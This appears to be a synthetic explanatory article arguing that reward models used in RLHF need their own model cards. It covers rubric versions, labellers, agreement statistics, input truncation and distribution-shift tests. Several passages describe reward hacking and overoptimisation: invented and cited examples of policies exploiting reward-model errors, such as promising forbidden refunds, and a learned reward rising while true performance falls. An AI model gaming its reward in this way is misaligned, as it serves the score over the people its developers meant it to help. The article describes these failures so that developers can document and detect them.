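# Model cards for reward models: what to record before a reward model is optimised against

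## Reward models and why they need their own model card

A reward model is a learned model that gives numerical scores to answers to a prompt. Developers of large language models train reward models because the qualities they want in an assistant, such as tact, are hard to write down as a formula, but most people can pick the better of two replies. A reward model trained on enough of these choices can score millions of answers in place of people. Developers then use these scores to train the language model further, so that it gives answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most people first saw its results in ChatGPT.

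A model card is a short, structured document that describes a model's origin, purpose, performance and weaknesses. Developers commonly publish one with a model that other people will use. Most reward models are used only during training, and the public sees only the resulting language model. Whether reward models still need their own cards depends on how their scores are used.

### From comparisons to optimisation

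The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step pipeline. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The language model being optimised is called the policy, and the copy it started from is called the reference policy.

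Suppose a shop wants a customer-service assistant. A customer writes that a parcel came late and asks for a refund. The language model produces two replies, and a labeller (a person or an AI system) marks the better one using a rubric, the written instructions for judging. After many thousands of such comparisons, the shop trains a scorer on them. The scorer is usually a language model with one extra layer that turns the model's internal representation of the finished reply into a single number.

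The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The formula subtracts one reply's score from the other's and passes the difference through the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. If the invented scorer gives one reply 2.0 and the other 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the first is about 77%. Training adjusts the scorer so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices labellers actually made. Only the difference enters the formula, so scores of 102.0 and 100.8 would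 give the same probability, and a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether a reply is good.

The simplest way to use the finished scorer is best-of-n: sample n answers from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Its standard objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

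the expected score of the policy's answers minus β times the KL divergence between the policy π and the reference policy. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. For each answer the policy gives, take the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and average. The result is zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 10 nats means that the policy makes its own answers about 22,000 times as probable as the reference policy did (as a geometric average).

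The number β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. Suppose the invented assistant can reach a mean score of 3.0 at 10 nats or 3.4 at 20 nats. With β at 0.1, the objective is 2.0 for the first policy and 1.4 for the second, so training favours the first, which stays closer to the starting model. With β at 0.02, the values are 2.8 and 3.0, so training favours the second. Lambert describes much of the research on RLHF as a matter of how to spend a "KL budget".

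### What counts as a reward model in 2026

The scalar scorer just described is the classic type, but there are others. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separates discriminative reward models, which output only a score, from generative ones, which write a critique and derive the score from it. Some reward models score a whole answer, and others score each step of a chain of reasoning. In the more controlled comparisons the survey collects, generative models are about five times slower than scalar scorers, and they can be more than a hundred times slower when critiques are long. That difference matters when a training run calls the scorer at every update, which helps explain why scalar scorers are still used.

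A rubric grader is a generative judge that works from explicit criteria, either fixed for all prompts or written for each one. Some recent systems generate the criteria themselves before they judge. It can be unclear what counts as "the model" here, because a developer can prompt an off-the-shelf language model to grade replies and use the grades as rewards without training anything. Changing one sentence in that prompt can change the reward, even though the weights stay the same.

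A programmatic verifier, unlike a learned reward model, is a hand-written check with a definite answer, such as whether code passes its unit tests or a number matches the known solution. Many authors also call learned reward models "verifiers", which can cause confusion. A programmatic verifier has no labellers, and its mistakes come from gaps in the specification, such as a test suite that misses a case. For the invented shop, such a program can check whether a reply quotes the right order number, but not whether the reply is courteous. Real pipelines mix the two. According to Lambert, the final reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with learned reward models for general preferences. A card for the learned part of such a mixture has to name the programmatic part as well, because the policy is trained on the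 sum of their rewards.

### What existing documentation covers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). At the time, users were discovering after release that commercial face-analysis systems failed on darker-skinned women, and they wanted such failures documented before anyone deployed a model. The proposed card is one to two pages long and has nine sections, on topics including intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, data, ethical considerations and caveats. Its core is disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each relevant group or condition, and for combinations of them, instead of giving one overall figure. The format caught on, at least in part. *What's documented in AI? Systematic Analysis of 32K AI Model Cards* (2024) found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

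One of the two worked examples in the original proposal is a text scorer, the toxicity classifier from the moderation service Perspective API. The card breaks down the results by term, showing that the first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" or "lesbian" and that version 5 improved. A reward model is a similar kind of scorer, so much of the template carries over.

Some of it does not. Mitchell and colleagues meant their cards for released models, and they left the question of who annotated the data, under what instructions and with how much agreement to separate documentation of the dataset. For a face detector that is a reasonable division of labour, because a face is there or it isn't. For a reward model the instructions and the labellers largely define what a high score means, and a card that leaves them out has left out the target. The template also takes for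 granted that a model's inputs come from the world. A reward model's inputs come from a policy that training is reshaping in response to its scores. (Both points are inferences from how the training works. Mitchell and colleagues were not writing about reward models.)

In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) address systems that change under feedback. They argue that a series of model cards, one per version, would not be enough, for three reasons. The effects of a deployed system shift as its designers update it. Cards do not record why designers chose a particular learning algorithm, what they expected of it and what evidence would challenge their assumptions. And people often reach a model only through an interface that can stay the same while the model behind it changes. A Reward Report is a living document in six sections. It includes how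 the designers engineered the reward and how they scaled its terms when combining several into one number, which cases of reward hacking (high reward without the intended behaviour) are already known in the domain, and which events should trigger a revision. They call the changelog the key difference from other documentation. Their main worked example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, and they ask, among other questions, which outputs would compel its designers to take it offline. However, a Reward Report covers the whole deployed system, and the reward function gets only a few entries among many.

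In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complain that almost nobody released reward models or evaluated them rigorously. They group their questions under data, model and optimisation. On data, they ask who the labellers are, whether professional crowdworkers follow the instructions or their own values, whether labelling hundreds of pairs in a row shifts a person's preferences, and whether developers treat disagreement between labellers as noise or as information. The questions about the model concern the underlying language model, whose biases the reward model may inherit. On optimisation, they ask whether training maximises the reward, whether it should, and whether the reward peaks at the same point as accuracy on held-out data. They observe that RLHF papers often omit the learning curves that would show this. They also ask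 whether a comparison about healthcare should weigh the same as one about food. Most of the questions also apply to methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, although Lambert, Gilbert and Zick note that auditing then has to work differently.

These questions are better suited to a research programme than to a form. The most practical advice comes from Liu and colleagues, who count rubrics, principles, verifier rules, prompts, aggregation methods, thresholds and normalisation schemes as parts of the reward function and advise developers to document and version all of them with the model. Normalisation belongs on that list because rescaling the scores can change which policy training prefers. If every score of the invented reward model is multiplied by four and β stays at 0.1, the policy at 10 nats gets 12.0 − 1.0 = 11.0 and the policy at 20 nats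 gets 13.6 − 2.0 = 11.6. Training now prefers the more distant policy, even though the Bradley–Terry ranking of any two replies is the same as before.

As of October 2026, no organisation appears to have adopted a standard model card for reward models, though a laboratory could well keep one internally without outsiders knowing.

### The argument for a separate card

The case for writing a reward model's card before optimisation starts depends on three factual claims. First, optimisation concentrates on whatever the reward model overrates. Second, reward models with the same accuracy can make very different errors. Third, when a reward model is trained, its developers know many facts that would help predict its errors, and those facts are easily lost.

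The claim about overrated answers follows in part from simple statistics. Suppose 16 replies are equally good and the scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the 16 scores will overstate the reply's quality by about 1.8 points on average, and the highest of 100 by about 2.5. The scorer is unbiased across all replies, but best-of-n tends to select the ones it overrates. This is harmless here because every reply is equally good. Harm requires errors that go along with some bad feature. If the invented scorer overrates replies that promise refunds against the shop's policy, selection and reinforcement learning will both produce more such promises. With enough optimisation, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. How much overrating matters therefore depends on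 whether the errors are systematic and how hard the developer optimises.

The claim about accuracy is easy to show on paper. Here are two invented scorers, each tested on the same 1,000 held-out comparisons:

| Comparisons | Errors, scorer A | Errors, scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in which the worse reply promises a forbidden refund | 25 | 90 |
| 900 others | 225 | 160 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |

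Scorer B is the better of the two on ordinary traffic, but an assistant would learn to give away money if it were optimised against B and not if it were optimised against the other scorer.

Real reward models show a comparable gap between accuracy and results. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues trained policies against reward models of similar accuracy and got markedly different performance, and that Chen and colleagues found a moderately accurate reward model sometimes produced a better language model than a more accurate one. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of paired answers, had rank correlations of only −0.4 to 0.4 with best-of-n results. Hidden errors may not explain all of this, since the survey also finds that a reward model whose scores barely vary across the policy's answers may train it poorly, however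 accurate the reward model is. Accuracy is still informative. In the survey's own experiment on step-by-step scorers, those with higher accuracy tended to do better in use, although a model with middling accuracy came first in four of six downstream tests. Even so, the evidence is enough to rule out a card that consists of one number.

The claim that facts get lost has less support. The best example is the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model and the template for much later work. It gives the number of prompts used for the reward model (33,000) and for reinforcement learning (31,000), but Lambert points out that it does not document whether prompts from one stage were reused in another. That is the first thing to check when working out how far the policy strayed from the data the reward model was trained on. Lambert and colleagues also note that developers sometimes calibrate preference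 data across labellers but do not always record or share how. Both examples show gaps in the public record, however, and OpenAI may have a private record of whether it reused prompts. A careful team could also recover a fair amount from its code and configurations, but not its reasoning, such as why it dropped a group of labellers or how it interpreted an ambiguous line in the rubric.

Some errors also cannot be known in advance, because they appear only when the policy starts producing answers unlike any in the training data. The team cannot list these in a card written before the run, but it can record the limits of the training data and commit to a condition for stopping. A threshold chosen after the team has seen the training curves is worth much less, because by then the team has a result to defend. Later findings belong in the changelog described by Gilbert and colleagues. A card's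 reliability still depends on its makers' honesty. Mitchell and colleagues concede this limit for their own proposal and recommend outside audits and adversarial testing alongside it.

Many practitioners would argue that reward models don't need model cards because only the final policy matters. On this view, nobody ships the reward model, so if the assistant tests well, the reward model was good enough. Lambert and colleagues describe this as the prevailing logic, in which a reward model "is deemed good when it is good for the downstream task". The objection is serious because a reward model's accuracy is only weakly linked to downstream results, and Liu and colleagues advise judging a reward model for reinforcement learning by the quality of the policy it yields.

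But testing the policy requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model, and nobody can establish that independence without knowing what went into the reward model. If the shop's final test uses the same labellers and rubric that produced scorer B, the assistant that hands out refunds will pass. If the policy fails the final test, there are several possible causes (the rubric, the data, the scaling, the length of the run), and the card lets the developer check them without repeating the work. Lambert and colleagues also warn that a private reward model may be reused to train the next model, in which case the first assistant's good results are little evidence of what the second will learn to exploit.

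The objection holds in some cases. If a team uses a reward model once, for a short run, and has an easy and trustworthy way to test the result, a card is hardly worth the afternoon it takes to write. The case for a card gets stronger as more teams optimise against the same reward model, and as more time passes between its training and its use.

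## Rubric and labellers

The rubric and the labellers largely define what a high score means, so a card has to record both in enough detail for a later team to tell whose choices the scores reflect.

### Versions of the rubric

A rubric version should include the exact text that labellers saw, the worked examples that came with it, the date it took effect, the changes from the previous version, and the share of the training labels made under it. (This definition is a proposal, not an existing standard.)

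The share of labels collected under each rubric version is easy to leave out, but it can decide what the reward model learns. Suppose that under the invented shop's first rubric, labellers should prefer a reply that offers something to a customer who asks for a refund after the deadline. Three weeks later the finance department objects, and under version 2 they should prefer a polite refusal. By then the shop has collected 70% of its labels on late refund requests. If labellers follow the rubric in force 95% of the time, the lenient reply wins 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68% of the comparisons, which gives it a score advantage of ln(0.68/0.32) ≈ 0.75 in the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model therefore favours lenient replies, contrary to the current rubric, even though labellers rarely made mistakes. Readers can't discover this from version 2 alone, but they can work it out if the card includes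 both texts and the 70/30 split, and the shop can then relabel or drop the older comparisons.

Such changes are probably common, given how teams buy preference data. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* describes a typical contract in which the buyer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions and the vendor then delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. A team that keeps some of the early labels may well have mixed rubric versions, so it should store the rubric version with every label, not just with the dataset.

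*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) includes the full ranking guidelines for an open NVIDIA dataset. Labellers had to put instruction following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. If two answers were otherwise tied, they had to prefer the shorter one. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to favour brevity in close cases, and only someone who had read that rule would know that the designers had asked for it.

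The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), used several rubrics at once. It kept the general guidelines but also asked labellers of code to consider comments and coding style, and labellers of languages other than English to penalise answers in the wrong language. Labellers also had to skip requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained only on this data would have learned from almost no judgements about how to refuse a dangerous request.

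Labellers or judges can also start to apply the same text differently. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) calls this semantic drift and proposes to measure it on a fixed set of reference answers:

$$\text{Drift}(c,t) = 1 - \operatorname{corr}\big(s_t(c),\, s_0(c)\big),$$

where $s_0(c)$ and $s_t(c)$ are the answers' scores on criterion $c$ at the start and at training step $t$. The measure is cheap, but it misses a lot. If a judge becomes one point stricter on every answer, the correlation is still 1 and the drift is zero. The survey also lists three causes of drift: the policy's answers change, the policy learns to satisfy the letter of a criterion but not its spirit, or the evaluator itself changes. On fixed answers only a change in the evaluator can show up, because a frozen judge will give the old answers the old scores (apart from noise) whatever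 the policy has learned. The method is better suited to human labellers, whose habits can change over a contract. The shop could slip the same 200 reference pairs into several batches and report how many verdicts changed.

### AI labellers

For an AI labeller, the model card should record the exact model version, the full judging prompt, the order in which the two answers appeared, and the sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Changing any of these can change the labels.

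Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The medians for the two judges were lower, at 4% and 6%, but each judge had eight pairs on which more than 20% of its verdicts went against its majority. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and the two judges agreed on 76% of pairs. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. These are small, older models, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs in which both answers were good, so the figures are probably worse than on typical data. However, two answers sampled from the same policy are often close in quality too.

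Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 72% of pairs. That number is hard to interpret because Yagubyan shuffled the order between trials, so "answer A" can't have been both the same text throughout and always shown first. If it was the same text, A may have been the better answer.

There is better evidence that the wording of an instruction affects a judge's answers. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two instructions that differed only in phrasing, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged to subtract the judge's own noise. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the loss exceeded the threshold they had set for a practically meaningful effect. The largest loss, about three times the next largest,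 occurred when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five. The software around the judge also mattered for one judge, which agreed with itself less often inside an agent program than through a direct connection.

Bellibatlu and colleagues also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, partly because the correct answer always came first, so a judge that always chose "A" looked perfect. The same mistake would do more damage in training data. If the shop's pipeline always listed the newer policy's answer first, a judge biased towards the first position would keep rating the newer policy as better. Human labellers may have a milder position bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference the second answer won 41.6% of tasks and the first 36.5%, although Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

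### Human labels and GPT-4 labels

The choice between human and AI labellers may also affect how a finished reward model performs on tests. The best-known published example is the card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, a reward model from 2024 whose training labels came from people. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench it scored 85.7%, against 91.4% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a competitor whose training data included GPT-4 labels. NVIDIA then split the category by who had supplied the correct answers:

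| Test subset | Correct answers from | Nemotron | Skywork | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Adversarial Manual | People | 76.1 | 78.3 | 2.2 |
| LLMBar Adversarial Neighbour | People | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.8 |
| LLMBar Natural | People | 95.0 | 96.0 | 1.0 |
| LLMBar Adversarial GPTInst | GPT-4 | 87.0 | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| LLMBar Adversarial GPTOut | GPT-4 | 72.3 | 91.5 | 19.2 |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 75.7 | 86.5 | 10.8 |

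Skywork and Nemotron scored within 2.2 points of each other on human-labelled subsets, but Nemotron was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. NVIDIA suggests that Skywork had learned from the GPT-4 labels in its training data to predict GPT-4's preferences rather than human ones.

This explanation comes from NVIDIA and excuses NVIDIA's weakest result. It fits the pattern well, but the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two reward models differ in base model, size and training set, and the subsets differ in their questions as well as their labels. HelpSteer3-Preference repeats the argument that RewardBench favours models trained on GPT-4's preferences, but that paper is also from NVIDIA. A stronger test would be to have people relabel the three GPT-4 subsets and see whether the gap closes. Until then, a card should name the labeller of every test set as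 well as of the training set, because a high score may only mean that the two had the same labeller.

### Human labellers

When people label the data, a card should record how the team recruited them, what expertise and languages it required, which countries they worked from, what they earned, how many labels each person made, how often they agreed, and what the team did when they disagreed. Such records are rarely public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models.

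HelpSteer3-Preference covers much of this list. Wang and colleagues report more than 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions, working for two vendors. Scale AI handled the general, science and coding tasks, and Translated handled the multilingual ones. Science labellers needed a relevant degree and coding labellers needed work experience in software. They could search the internet but not use language models. People in the United States made up 57% of the labellers on general tasks but only 25% on coding, where India and Egypt together supplied 35%. The paper gives no amounts for pay. It reports only that Translated's active labellers earn at least their local minimum wage, and that Scale AI's rates depend on the project, the skills and the local cost of living.

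Each of the 40,476 released samples received three to five labels, which works out to an average of between 19 and 32 labels per labeller. The average would be the same if fifty people had made most of the labels, but the reward model would then largely reflect those fifty people's judgements. A card should therefore give the distribution of labels per labeller, or at least the share made by the most active 1%.

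The vendor may matter too. On Scale AI's three subsets, verdicts clustered at "better" for one answer or the other, while Translated's clustered around no overall preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier. Neither explanation fits all the data, because Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where verdicts clustered around no overall preference, and the coding prompts came from the same older collection as the multilingual ones.

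Background facts about labellers are also a poor guide to whether their judgements are stable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two public datasets of ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of near-identical items differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One labeller rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings, 29% of ratings moved by more than 15 points between prompts with the same meaning. Removing the least consistent labellers from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, because consistent labellers tended to rate prompts as more harmful. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency.

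Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these labellers would produce a better reward model, and the 29% comes from only three pairs of prompts. They accept that choosing between two concrete answers can be easier than answering a question about abstract preferences. Still, a team can measure the problem in its own data with little extra work by showing each labeller a few pairs twice and reporting how often the verdict changes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that conditions during the work change a labeller's state and shift many labels in the same direction. To check for that, a team would need to know when each person made each label.

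These details can identify people. In the HelpSteer3-Preference table, some countries have a share below 0.05%, or at most about three labellers. If the table also gave degree subjects and pay, a colleague could probably name them. Labellers had agreed to the use of their data for model training, which is not the same as agreeing to a public profile. A reasonable compromise is to keep individual label records under pseudonyms with restricted access, and to print only grouped figures on the card, merging any group of fewer than, say, 20 people. The drawback is that the groups too small to print may be the ones whose preferences the reward model handles worst.

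### Agreement and aggregation

Teams often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected if labellers chose independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The HelpSteer papers use a weighted version in which large disagreements count for much more than small ones.

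The agreement figure depends heavily on whether the team calculates it before or after filtering the data. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five labellers from Scale AI compared each pair on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), with no option for a tie. The raw kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. They then dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs and a kappa of 0.878.

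They present the increase in kappa as a sign that removing outliers works, but part of it follows from the procedure. Suppose five labellers give −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. The three closest labels are −2, −2 and −1, their average rounds to −2, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear preference for the first answer. Neither the label nor the final kappa reflects that two of the five labellers preferred the second answer, one of them strongly.

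Even the HelpSteer3-Preference paper seems to mix up the filtering stages. It gives a kappa of 0.890 for its own 40,476 samples, including those that average to zero, and compares it with 0.878 for 9,125 samples of HelpSteer2-Preference. But the earlier paper reports 0.878 only for the 7,118 pairs that remained after the last filtering step. The comparable figure appears to be 0.843, which would make the newer dataset's advantage larger than its paper claims. A card should give the raw agreement first, then each filtering step with the number of pairs it removed.

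### What disagreement means

Low agreement can come from careless labellers or from labellers who want different things. Suppose that 60% of the shop's labels come from its support staff, who prefer answer A, a brisk two-sentence reply, to answer B, a longer and more apologetic one, with probability 0.9. The other 40% come from customers, who prefer A with probability 0.2. The pooled rate is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62,$$

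which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49 in favour of A. The staff's own gap is ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 and the customers' is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39. The reward model has learned a mild preference for A, and neither group has a mild preference. If the shop then optimises hard, the assistant will nearly always give answer A, which customers would reject four times out of five.

The result also depends on which labellers were available. If staff supplied less than 43% of the labels, answer B would get the higher score. The method of aggregation matters too, even if no labeller changes their mind. If the shop instead picked three labellers at random for each pair and kept only the majority verdict, A would win 68% of the time and the gap would rise to 0.74.

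A single group that prefers A with probability 0.9 would produce the same 62% if 35% of its labels were flipped at random. That would be much less of a problem, because random errors weaken a preference but more data can make up for them. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels at random in four preference datasets, and the reward models still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. The predicted probabilities moved towards 50% but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. More data from the same mix of staff and customers, however, would only make the shop more certain of 62%. Nobody can tell the two cases apart without knowing which group each label came from.

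Even then, the right response depends on why the shop asked these people in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labellers. Under extension, they apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time for. Under evidence, they help the designers find something out, either a fact or what a community thinks. Under authority, they have a right to decide, as representatives of the wider population. The role affects whom to recruit and what to do with a dissenting label:

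| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Error, which designers may overrule | One verdict per pair |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Somebody is probably wrong | Usually one verdict per pair |
| Evidence about preferences | A representative sample, or good judges of local opinion | Part of the finding | Keep the proportions |
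| Authority | A random, representative sample | A dispute that needs a fair procedure | Majority rule as a starting point |

If the shop wants both groups to apply its house style, the customers are wrong, and the shop can retrain or overrule them. If it wants to know what customers like, it should not have pooled them with its staff, because the 62% depends on how many of each it happened to recruit. If it has promised customers a say, it must recruit a representative sample of them and accept the result even if it dislikes it.

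Coyne's examples suggest that real projects are often unclear about this. The InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences, and it screened labellers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, which is extension. But it also told labellers to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standard applied. Coyne thinks such vague instructions may partly explain the low agreement many projects report. The HelpSteer filters drop outliers, which makes sense for extension and for facts, but when two answers differ only in tone, the outliers may be people with different tastes.

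An AI labeller also needs a role. When designers write principles and a language model applies them, Coyne treats the choice of principles as extension. The model's interpretation of those principles then counts as a kind of evidence, drawn from its training text.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting the labelling into separate qualities and choosing the labellers' role for each. This costs more, and it leaves open how to weigh qualities that conflict. The argument is mostly philosophical, though Coyne cites some evidence that labels for separate aspects work better than overall ones. The simplest version for a card is one line for each part of the rubric. The shop could write that its labellers extend management's judgement on tone, supply evidence about facts when they check refund rules, and evidence about preferences when they judge whether a reply would offend a customer. If a later team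 found that customers and staff disagreed about a brisk reply, it would then know whose labels to keep.

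## Prompts and policies covered, and tests beyond them

A card also has to record which prompts and answers the labellers judged. Prompt coverage is the range of topics, languages, lengths and numbers of turns among the prompts in the training data. Policy coverage is the range of models that wrote the answers, including the exact checkpoint, sampling temperature and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) for each.

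The card should cross-tabulate prompt types against the policies that wrote the answers, because separate totals can hide a gap. Suppose the invented shop has 30,000 comparisons, 20% of them from multi-turn conversations, and its old assistant wrote half of all the answers and the reference policy the rest. If every multi-turn conversation came from the old assistant's logs, the training data contains no judgement on how the reference policy handles the third message of a complaint.

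Which prompts matter depends on how the team will use the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that reinforcement learning (RL) applies the reward model only to prompts in the RL training set, whereas best-of-n applies it to whatever prompts users send. A card should therefore name the prompt set for the coming run and state how much it overlaps with the labelled prompts.

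### Familiar prompts, unfamiliar answers

A reward model can fail on a new policy even when the prompts haven't changed. Suppose the shop's old assistant quoted a clause of the refund policy only when it had looked the clause up, so 90% of replies with a quotation were correct. The reward model learns that quotations go with good replies. A newer assistant quotes a clause in every reply and makes some of them up. Customers ask the same questions, but the reward model still gives points for quotations when they no longer distinguish good replies from bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's answers.

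LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, tested the two kinds of shift separately. They took one small reward model, gave it pairs of English summaries, and then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German:

| Prompts | Answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% |
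| Translated | English | 70.3% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% |

Translating the answers cost 6.6 points and translating the prompts only 2.0. A likely reason is that both answers share the prompt, so some of the damage cancels out when the formula subtracts one score from the other. The experiment is old and covers a single model, and machine translation may itself have blurred the differences between the summaries. (The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the 65.7% to random changes of words. LeVine and colleagues ran that test too, but this figure comes from translation.)

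Real policies differ less drastically. According to the same survey, Llama models tend to write fewer and more structured reasoning steps, while Qwen models write longer answers. The survey also reports that implicit reward models, which derive their scores from a policy trained directly on comparisons, lose up to 7% accuracy when scoring another policy's answers.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives an example from Atari games, in which a new agent was trained from scratch using a frozen, fully trained reward model. The reward it received from the model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply.

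One theoretical result is a good reason to test the policy about to be trained before any other, but it doesn't make the other tests unnecessary. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong scores hardly affect training if the policy is very unlikely to give the affected answers at the start. If that held in general, a team could ignore strange answers that its policy almost never gives. However, the proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt, and the permitted starting probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the guarantee is of very little use for a long run.

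The starting policy also matters because a reward model can separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly equal scores to another's, as Razin and colleagues show. Their lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so it doubles when the variance falls to an eighth of its value. The shop could sample 16 replies per prompt from the policy it is about to train, put the scores on a common scale, and report their typical spread per prompt.

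### The scorer's input

A card also has to specify what text reaches the reward model, because two pipelines can feed it different versions of the same conversation. Based on how such pipelines work, the proposed basic entries are the maximum input length, whether the software cuts longer inputs from the start or the end, and the template that joins the messages.

Suppose the shop's software cuts inputs to 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads. If it cuts from the end, the scorer never receives the last paragraph of a long reply, so the policy's reply can include any promise there without penalty. If it cuts from the beginning, it removes the system prompt first, including the rule that refunds end after 30 days.

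Tool output creates a similar problem. If an assistant looks up an order and replies that the parcel arrived on 3 May, a scorer that receives only the reply cannot tell whether the date is correct or invented, even if labellers saw the lookup and rewarded accuracy. The card should record whether labellers and scorer had the same information. It should also record this for hidden reasoning, the text that some policies write before the visible reply. If the pipeline passes that reasoning to the scorer, training will also shape it towards whatever scores well, and a reward model trained only on visible replies has no relevant labels for judging it.

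A generative judge's results also depend on the format of the question. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) asked such judges either to pick the best of four answers or to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10, and found that the ratings often tied. They report each judge's result in whichever format suited it better. That is fair for a leaderboard, but a training pipeline will use only one format, so the card should give the result for that format.

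### Choosing slices

A slice is a defined subset of test cases with its own result. A distribution-shift slice differs from the training data in one stated way. Before scoring any pairs, the team should write a rule for each slice that sorts cases without using the reward model's scores, fix the number of pairs, and date the list. Otherwise the team could too easily keep only the slices with good results.

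The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit for equal scores, which is a sensible convention. For the invented shop, a list with results might look like this:

| Slice | Pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kinds of prompt, same policies | 1,000 | 80% | ±2.5 |
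| Held-out prompt type: warranty disputes | 400 | 77% | ±4.1 |
| Answers from a newer model | 400 | 73% | ±4.4 |
| Answers from the policy about to be trained | 400 | 69% | ±4.5 |
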